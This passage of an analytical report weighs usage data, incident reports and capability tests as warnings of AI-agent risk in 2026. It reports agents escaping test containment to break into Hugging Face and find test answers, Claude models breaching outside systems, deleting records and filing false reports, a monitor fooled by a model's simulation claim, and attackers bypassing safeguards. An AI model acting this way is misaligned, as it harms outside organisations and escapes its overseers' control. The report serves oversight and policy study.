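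### Gaps in the records

Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and customers of other companies may use agents differently. *AgentLogs* provides a partial outside check, with 28.5 million tool calls by agents running on models from several developers. Claude models ran 56 percent of its sessions and OpenAI's GPT models 18 percent. But one agent, GitHub's Copilot, accounts for 98.8 percent of the runs, so the dataset adds more variety in models than in products. Stein's data cover tools from many companies, but they come from registries that serve mainly Western developers and probably undercount use in China.

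Usage records also don't always show whether an agent was doing real work or being tested. The riskiest group of actions in Anthropic's sample involved building hidden ways to steal API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. Anthropic believes that many of these cases were security evaluations, and it could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place. A trigger based on apparent data theft would therefore often fire on harmless activity. Discounting everything that looks like a test would also be risky, because a criminal could describe an attack as one.

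Anthropic protects individual customers' privacy by leaving out any group of actions that too few customers perform. A dangerous use by one or two customers would therefore not appear in the published results. The company can run separate checks for abuse, but a regulator could not learn of such a case from the study.

Tool records become less informative as tools become more general. A payment tool's name roughly indicates what an agent can do with it, but an agent can use a browser tool to book a train or empty an account. In *AgentLogs*, 37 percent of calls involve the command line, which can list files or delete them. Stein warns that his method will stop being useful if agents write their own tools as they need them, which may happen soon. The share of new servers showing signs of being built with AI help rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. Stein suggests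 tracking the instructions people publish for using general tools, since these describe particular tasks.

Some of the most autonomous work is not measured, even where records of it exist. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions covers only interactive use, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. It excludes non-interactive use, in which an agent may run on a schedule or at another program's request, with nobody there to interrupt it. Anthropic says non-interactive use is "a substantial share of activity" and plans to develop ways to measure it.

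Developers' own use of agents matters most for the risk that AI speeds up its own development, but it is the hardest use to see from outside. Registries of public tools do not cover it, and business surveys are too broad to isolate a handful of laboratories. Anthropic's figures on how often its staff step in are an exception, but they are averages that the company chose to publish. A trigger based on internal use would work only if developers had to report that use, or if outside evaluators had the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic in October 2026.

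## Incident reports

The best-documented agent incidents of 2026 arose from developers' use of agents inside their own companies, which outsiders see little of. Agents that developers were training or testing acted on real systems belonging to other people, without any criminal directing them.

### The cases of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data but did not affect OpenAI's customers.

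Two months earlier, someone flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with more than 2,000 packages, many of them malicious. RubyGems closed new sign-ups for four days. In September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced the flood to OpenAI's agents. Their evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and the agents were gathering the same kind of information as others that had misused public wikis. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as theirs, reports that OpenAI has confirmed the wiki agents were its own. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reported on 15 September that the company was looking into the link.

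Anthropic found four cases in its own records in which a Claude model gained access to real systems while taking a cybersecurity test built by an outside partner. Each time, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the first three cases. One model accessed several hundred rows of data in a company's database. Another published a malicious package that 15 real systems ran, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The third broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic disclosed the fourth case on 9 September.

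In October the company reported milder cases. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but it submitted incomplete applications on the State Department's real website, once in May and 19 times in August. Another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

The table gives the dates and delays. Some delays are ranges because the companies gave only the month.

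| Case | Happened | Detected | Disclosed | Event to detection | Detection to disclosure | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | 6 to 8 months | 1 to 6 weeks | Unauthorised access to outside systems |
| Anthropic, three other models | From April | 24 July | 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest | 6 days | Access to three organisations' systems, data and credentials |
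| RubyGems, probably OpenAI | 11–12 May | Flood: 12 May. Likely source: by 11 September | Flood: 12 May. Likely source: 11 September | 1 day for the flood, 4 months for the source | None for the flood, unknown for the source | Sign-ups closed for four days; possible theft of users' keys |
| Anthropic, visa forms | 1 in May, 19 in August | Late September | 9 October | 4 to 5 months for the first, 3 weeks to 2 months for the rest | 9 to 18 days | None; the department processed no form |
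| Anthropic, police tip | July | Late September | 9 October | 2 to 3 months | 9 to 18 days | A false lead in a homicide case |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 21 July | 8 days | 2 days | Loss of credentials and some private data |
| OpenAI, September | 20 September | 20 September | 25 September | 15 minutes | 5 days | None reported |

The last row comes from 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of OpenAI's own report. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot it was not supposed to use. An automated monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

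### Where the time went

In most of the slow cases, nearly all of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident. After Anthropic found the first three incidents, it took three days to tell the organisations involved and six days to tell the public. For the visa form that its model filed in May, the delay was more than four months, and reporting as soon as Anthropic found out would have shortened it by at most 18 days. Requiring immediate disclosure would therefore not remove most of the delay.

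Victims did not always notice these incidents, and those that did lacked important facts about them. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure, the two that the company could reach had not noticed the break-ins. RubyGems noticed its flood within a day because thousands of packages are hard to miss, but nobody knew its purpose. The agents were collecting public information from British local government websites, which puzzled the security companies that studied the flood. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and told the public on 16 July, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. Tom's Hardware counts ten days from the break-in until Hugging Face found out. A victim may see that something is wrong, but usually only the developer has the records needed to link the damage to a particular model.

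The eight days for Hugging Face leave out an earlier warning at OpenAI. In late May, one of the company's teams noticed that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders handling it did not know about the unauthorised communication. They fixed what they had found and the tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face began six days later. OpenAI had about six weeks of warning but did not use it, because the people who noticed the problem were not the ones who could act on it.

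The September detection was much faster, which suggests that better monitoring can cut the delay from days to minutes. But recent delays also look shorter than they are. A September event that takes six months to find will not appear in any table until March 2027, so the September cases known in December are the ones companies found quickly.

Long delays also make the evidence out of date. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February and METR later estimated to have a 12-hour time horizon. Anthropic found the incident in August, when the model had been on sale for about six months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best agents' time horizons would have grown almost fourfold between the incident and its discovery.

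### Incidents without customers

No one could have predicted these events from the adoption figures in the previous section. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no customers. Anthropic's January case involved a version that was not yet on sale, and one of the other three cases involved an internal research model. If public use of agents had stayed flat all year, the developers would presumably have run much the same tests and got similar results.

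Tool downloads and incidents both rose during 2026, so a chart could easily make one look like a forecast of the other. More capable agents probably contributed to both, because customers want them and developers test them on harder tasks.

The relevant exposure was inside the developers themselves. Useful figures would have included how many tests ran with reduced safeguards, how many test environments could reach the internet, and how many tasks had no solution. OpenAI looked at the last of these after the Hugging Face incident. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the incident, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents with an impossible task tended to keep going and take bigger risks. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks beforehand, but a survey of businesses could not have revealed them.

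This applies to the cases in the table, not to every incident. *Scoop*, a report for Axios (Mills, 2026), describes many more cases under review at OpenAI and Anthropic, some from real-world use. In one case, OpenAI agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

### How an incident can come early

These agents failed early in the chain that leads from a model's ability to serious harm, before customers had access and before anyone used the model widely. People usually think of incidents as late evidence because in most industries a product fails after people have bought it. No one has reported any deaths or large, lasting losses from these incidents. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot".

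An incident in testing can therefore provide fairly strong evidence early. A capability test can show that an agent can break into a company, but the Hugging Face incident showed that agents would do so without being asked, against a company that was actively defending itself. That removes several of the doubts about inferring risk from test scores. In the earlier worked example, incidents were the worse trigger for large losses only because acting on them averted 30 percent of the harm instead of 80 percent. Acting on an incident that a developer notices before release could avert about as much harm as acting on a test result.

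An incident can serve as a warning only if someone notices it in time. Anthropic's January incident happened before the model's release and would have been an excellent early warning, but nobody noticed it until August.

It is less clear how much these incidents show about the agents customers use, because the developers had removed safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the guardrails on its products would have detected the behaviour. Anthropic tested its own safeguards against the three incidents it disclosed in July. The filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and the checks that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event missed the case with the malicious package, because the monitor accepted the model's own argument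 that it was in a simulation. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nobody outside the company could check its assurances about safeguards while it withheld the logs.

Developers routinely test agents without these safeguards, so the incidents are direct evidence of the damage that agents working inside a developer can do, whether there or elsewhere. The missing safeguards are no reason to discount the evidence for this risk.

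### What the first report got wrong

A quick report is more useful for a trigger, but its first explanation may prove wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It said Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that account. The September assessment found that the models had leaned towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also reported that the model that reached a company's database had deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned.

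The revision rested on experiments. Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious package, from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Hints that the targets were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also built a simulation of the situation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

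Experiments like these turn a single event into a test that a developer can repeat on every new model. A single incident cannot show whether the next model is safer, but a fall from 80 to 30 percent is some evidence that it is. This evidence is limited because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic had tests for misbehaviour before the incidents, but they gave no warning of anything this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. Incidents are useful partly because they show which tests were missing.

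### What a count leaves out

The 2026 cases show that incident counts would be hard to interpret if a regulator used them as a trigger, for example by acting after ten incidents in a quarter.

Even what counts as one incident is uncertain. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the Hugging Face case as one incident with 12 reports, while Mills describes hundreds of agents taking part. Anthropic counts four test runs against the same company as one incident. The visa forms could be counted as one incident or 20, so whether they alone would have set off a trigger of ten incidents in a quarter depends on the counting method.

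Interpreting a count also requires knowing how many times an incident could have happened. In its first search, Anthropic found that six of 141,006 test runs had reached real systems, or one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute ran 122 cybersecurity challenges with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to KRDO, an American broadcaster, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of them, or one in 12. The second rate is about 1,900 times the first, but the tests and counts differed. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it counted unsanctioned actions in general, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Neither rate applies to an office assistant that manages someone's calendar.

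The largest reported count of incidents comes with the least precise figure for the number of runs. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in September. Some came from exercises in which the companies tried to make their models misbehave, many of the attempts failed, and most caused no known harm. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, or more. If there were 20,000 incidents, agents misbehaved in one run in ten if there were 200,000 runs, or one in 100 if there were two million. Each run can also contain many actions, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody has published a rate per action.

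A count also doesn't show how many incidents remain undiscovered. After its first search missed the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of a search. A method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and these four were easier to find because the search's designers knew what they looked like.

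The September result covered only incidents of "similar or worse severity", but Infosecurity Magazine left out that qualifier and reported that the wider search had found no additional cases. By then, a Claude model had already filed all 20 visa forms, which Anthropic discovered later that month. Filing them was much less serious than a break-in, so it doesn't contradict the September result, but a reader who took that result to mean "no other incidents" would have been wrong.

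Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits. He says the company did not answer. Willison sees two possible explanations for OpenAI's failure to tell RubyGems about the flood. Either the company could not find the attack in its own logs, even after two similar cases, or it knew and kept quiet. Both would mean the official count is too low.

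A rise in reports may only mean that companies are looking harder. Anthropic's total of break-ins rose from three to four between July and September, but the fourth had happened before the other three. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 incidents in one quarter and the company finds 10 percent of them. In the next quarter they cause 80 and it finds half. Reported incidents rise from 10 to 40 while actual incidents fall by a fifth. A trigger based on the reported count would fire even though incidents had fallen, and the company would be penalized for finding more of them.

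A company could avoid this by searching a random sample of the same size in the same way each month. For rare events, the sample would have to be huge. At the rate in Anthropic's first search, 100,000 runs would contain about four break-ins. If the next month's sample contained eight, the rate might have doubled, but even with an unchanged rate, twelve break-ins over two months would split at least that unevenly about 39 percent of the time. Near misses are more common, so they would give a steadier signal. A rise from 400 to 800 near misses under the same search could not plausibly be due to chance.

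### The incentive not to look

Anthropic began its first review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. Casar pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the earlier break-ins. If the company had not reviewed its old transcripts, quite possibly nobody would have known about them.

The developer's search of its records led to letters from Congress and a public reprimand from the White House. The Philadelphia police criticised it for taking about two months to detect and report the false tip. A developer with equally bad records would have avoided all of this if it had never searched them.

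A company's incentive to look for incidents depends on the chance that someone else finds them first. Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosing an incident costs a company $5 million in legal fees and lost business, while having an outsider expose it costs $20 million. Ignoring the cost of the search, looking then saves money only if the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. Outsiders could trace the RubyGems flood because the packages were public, but they had no public trail to follow for Anthropic's break-ins, which two of the victims had not noticed. Finding a small failure may also prevent a ruinous one, a benefit these figures leave out.

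Detailed reports can also create legal risk for the companies that write them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid account sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere need this information to prevent the next incident, but it would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies may respond by reporting less. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), left out detail and did not name the organisations affected, though it gave different reasons. The organisations had asked for this, and naming them could have exposed weaknesses in their systems.

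A rule could require companies to keep complete logs and search them to a set standard, and treat a failure to search as the offence. Stiffer penalties for late reporting would not be enough on their own, because they would not cover incidents a company never discovers. Outside investigators can also do some of the searching. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, including transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents. But the agreement was voluntary, and a company with more to hide could refuse one.

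### What the incidents set off

On 18 August, 30 days after OpenAI detected the Hugging Face intrusion, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Some of the slowdown may have begun sooner. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July, and OpenAI says in its own account that its initial response included delays to its largest training runs.

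The second pause came sooner after the incident. By OpenAI's later account, it began on 20 September, the day of the incident, and ended 11 days later, on 1 October. It covered training, evaluation and some internal use of the most capable models, while ChatGPT and the services for other businesses kept running. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had also acted beyond their instructions on federal government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to the 20 September escape and reports that a kill switch failed, so early detection did not guarantee that the company could stop the agent at once.

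OpenAI considered the September escape less severe than the July one, yet it responded faster. A short pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so weaker evidence can justify it. A few days later, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

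OpenAI seems to have decided on each pause after seeing the incident, without a trigger agreed in advance, so another developer with the same evidence could have chosen not to pause. OpenAI promised to resume when it was "confident" in its safeguards, a condition that outsiders could not check.

The American government acted next. In late September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But on 9 October, the day Anthropic told the White House about the visa forms and other cases, the administration's Super Intelligence Force declared that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name. In its statement, the Force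 called the process "not optional" but set out no penalties.

The severity of an incident did not reliably predict the response. The visa forms harmed nobody but led to this demand, while the earlier break-in at Hugging Face had exposed a company's credentials and private data without leading to one. The forms may have counted for more because they reached the government's own systems, or because they followed three months of other disclosures.

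Within about a week, the task force had put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies had published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. According to Hoefer, such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Under these definitions, what OpenAI's team saw in late May would probably have counted, six weeks before Hugging Face suffered any harm.

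### What the law requires

Reporting duties in state and European law are binding but generally start later. Gomez and colleagues found that most of those in California and the EU begin only after confirmed harm. The 20 visa forms would therefore probably not have qualified, since no one processed them, and neither would the warning signs in May. The break-ins are harder to classify, because a lawyer would have to decide whether stolen credentials or deleted records amount to the kind of harm each law lists. The binding rules would thus miss many of the early signals, and the definition that would cover them is in voluntary guidance.

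New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have safety protocols, testing, audits and a process for reporting incidents. It also set up an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes the act as an important step with several gaps. The act covers models based on how much money and computing power went into training them, but the danger from an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. A small model with access to a company's bank account could do serious damage and not be covered.

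The act also relies on the developer to know what its models are doing. That is reasonable for a test in the developer's own data centre, but not when a company downloads a model with published weights and runs it on its own machines, because the developer never sees the logs. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. They also warn that the act gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. There is no agreed standard yet for what counts as an AI incident or how to investigate one, so even honest reports from two companies may not be comparable.

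## When each signal appeared for AI-run cyberattacks

Capability tests, providers' logs and incident reports now provide dated signals for cyberattacks run by AI agents. A model first completed an expert-level hacking task about five months before the first documented spying campaign run mostly by AI. Ten months after that campaign, the number of software flaws published each month had doubled. But the first public overview of the test results came out after the campaign was public knowledge, and fixing the flaws that AI finds is taking far longer than the warning lasted.

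### The test record

Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models can attack computers, grading tasks by the experience a person would need. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in late 2023 succeeded at fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By 2025, the best models succeeded half the time. That year, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. Such tasks usually require more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* dates this first success to April 2025.

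These results were weak evidence that a real attack was close, because each task tested only one skill. AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to chain many steps together, and in 2025 models still rarely got past the early stages. Anyone who saw all of these results in the middle of that year could reasonably have concluded that AI could not yet carry out a whole attack.

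The pace was also hard to judge. In mid-2025, the best models could complete cyber tasks of about an hour half the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this task length was doubling every eight months, which it described as an upper bound, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. By a rough calculation, the first estimate implied that models would reach eight-hour tasks in mid-2027, and the second in about September 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, about five months earlier than even the revised estimate implied.

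### The first AI-run campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

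The division of labour explains how a real campaign could come before any model had completed one of AISI's ranges. The attackers didn't need an agent that could do everything alone or succeed often. If "a handful" means five, they got into one target in six, which would look like failure on most tests. A trigger that required an agent to complete a full simulated attack unaided would have fired in April 2026, seven months after Anthropic detected the real campaign.

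The five-month lead time also depends on what counts as the first misuse. In June 2025 Anthropic had identified an earlier case in which a person directed break-ins with Claude's help, and counting that case as the first misuse cuts the lead time to two months. The September campaign must also have begun before Anthropic noticed it. Anthropic can see only its own models, so earlier attacks may have used other developers' models. Each of these would shorten the lead time. The attribution to China and the 80 to 90 percent estimate both rest on records that only Anthropic holds.

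### Claude Mythos Preview

The next strong signals came in the spring of 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported on 6 March that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a month later, on 7 April. In AISI's tests, the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks. It was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts, and also completed a second simulated attack that no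 earlier model had completed.

AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Without waiting to find out, Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same abilities and wanted defenders to have a head start. Anthropic therefore acted on what the model could do, before anyone was known to have misused it.

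### The surge in recorded flaws

Security researchers record newly found software flaws in a public catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. According to Greig (2026) in *Google*, Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026, more than 10,000 in July and 10,740 in August. In late September, experts projected 96,000 CVEs for the full year. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. That is more than double the figure for all of 2025, according to Jørgenrud (2026) in *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert*.

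The start of the surge is hard to date. Greig cites official American figures showing that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier. That was barely above normal, because submissions had grown 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, or about 29 percent a year. The doubling by July was far outside that trend, so July is a safer date for a change in volume.

A flaw is recorded when somebody finds and reports it, often so that the software's maker can fix it, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. Defenders use the same AI tools as attackers, so a rising count could mean that software is getting safer.

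The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a more direct measure of harm. Google counted 141 that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At an annual rate, that is an increase of about two thirds. The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited hardly changed, because disclosures grew as well. It was about two in every thousand of the roughly 67,000 CVEs published by late September, compared with at least 2.5 in a thousand in 2025. A trigger based on the share would not have fired despite the increase in exploited flaws. The 2026 share may still rise, since attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws.

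It is also uncertain how much of this was due to AI. Google's researchers think AI is changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited, but they say only that attackers may be using it to exploit known flaws faster. A few vendors account for many of the year's disclosures. Anthropic's programme accounts for very little of the total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits the company with 442 CVEs, about 0.5 percent of the year's count as of early November.

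### How the answer depends on the warning

The table shows the lead time from each of five possible warnings to the first misuse, taken to be the September 2025 campaign, and to the change in volume, dated to July 2026.

| What counts as the warning | Date | Lead time to the AI-run campaign | Lead time to doubled disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models manage a few apprentice-level tasks | Late 2023 | Nearly 2 years | More than 2.5 years |
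| First expert-level success | April 2025 | 5 months | 15 months |
| AISI publishes its overview | December 2025 | None (3 months late) | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 finds 22 Firefox flaws | March 2026 | None (6 months late) | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview completes a full simulated attack | April 2026 | None (7 months late) | 3 months |

The two-year figure relies on hindsight. A success rate below 9 percent on beginners' work is about what one would expect from a harmless model, so it would have been a very weak signal, and a trigger set there would have fired long before anyone knew how to respond. Expert-level success is the most defensible trigger, because someone writing a policy in 2024 could plausibly have picked it in advance. By that standard, the tests gave about five months' warning of the first AI-run campaign.

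Most people did not get those five months of warning. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI published its first public overview of its tests on 18 December 2025, five weeks after Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November. The British government could have acted on AISI's results sooner, but a bank or hospital relying on published evidence would have heard about the attack before the overview came out.

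A single case of models first reaching expert level cannot show how strong that signal was. The five-month gap also does not apply to other risks. Models overtook PhD-level experts on AISI's biology questions in early 2024, but a biological attack also needs a laboratory and materials, whereas a cyberattack needs little beyond a model and an internet connection.

### What usage data showed

Adoption figures gave no warning of the campaign, and there is no reason to think they could have. A single group used Claude Code to attack 30 organisations, and it would not have shown up in a survey of businesses or in Anthropic's published usage studies, which omit rare activity. The attackers also built their own software to connect Claude to standard security tools, so that software probably would not have appeared in the public registries that Stein studied.

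Records of individual accounts were more useful. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several every second, a rate no human team could match. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected.

That was strong evidence, but it came too late for the organisations already breached. It may have protected some of the other targets, and it gave everyone else a warning about what agents could now do. Individual requests would have been much weaker evidence, because each one resembled ordinary security work.

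This kind of detection works only while the provider can see the traffic, so it fails once attackers can run a model with published weights on their own machines. Download counts would show that people have the model, but not what they use it for.

### What the warning bought

The restricted release gave defenders at most about five months before a comparable model was openly available. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, had published the weights of GLM-5.3 by early September 2026. Fasano and colleagues found that it was also good at building complete attacks, and that simple methods got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for a Zhipu competitor, but a US government evaluation that month also rated the model's cyber abilities highly.

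The delay was about as long as past experience would suggest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. For a closed model released in April 2026, that gap suggested an open equivalent between August and November. A developer planning a restricted release can therefore estimate roughly when open models will match the restricted one.

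Defenders used the head start mainly to find flaws, and Fasano and colleagues report more than 10,000 in critical software. Fixing them took longer. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. In early November, it listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

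The 217 is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference to the ledger's narrower "fixed" label and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also repair their own products without appearing in the ledger. Still, 629 is only 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported.

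*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes on 22 May, an earlier count that allows an estimate of the response time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average monthly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | About 650 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 | About 100 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 | About 550 |

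At 100 fixes a month, the November backlog would take almost four years to clear, even if no new reports arrived. That estimate is too high if many of the reports are wrong, and some are. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of these unchecked reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Even if all 3,225 were false alarms and every fix so far came from the 1,862 checked reports, 1,233 real flaws would remain. Fixing them at the same pace would take a little over a year, more than twice as long as the head start.

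People are the bottleneck at each stage of fixing a flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Maintainers then have to write a fix, and customers have to install it, sometimes with little time before attackers use the flaw. An AI agent found one serious flaw in business software, and Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its disclosure and five more within a week.

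It is harder to tell how much harm the head start prevented. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of Anthropic's 442 CVEs. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, so its launch is weak evidence of what would happen if a model were released without them.

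GLM-5.3 is a better test, but it is too early to judge the result. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) relays AI commentator Nathan Lambert's finding that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Anthropic took two months to disclose the 2025 campaign after detecting it, and with an open model there may be no provider to detect an attack. The lack of publicly linked attacks after a month is therefore weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

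Until now, Anthropic has given maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027, with exceptions for software that is slow to repair. The company says different models increasingly find the same flaws, so flaws no longer stay secret for months. The new deadlines fit the shorter lead time, but they do not give maintainers more working hours to meet them. Recruiting and training reviewers from the first expert-level success, in April 2025, would have allowed about 17 months of preparation before GLM-5.3 arrived.

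## The case for acting on capability evidence

Fixing the flaws AI has found will take far longer than the head start defenders got from the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Advocates of precaution see this as a reason to start work on safeguards as soon as a dangerous ability appears. They argue that some harms are severe and irreversible, that institutions respond slowly, and that an ability can spread before anyone sees its effects. If all of that is true, a lack of proof that agents will cause harm is a poor reason to delay.

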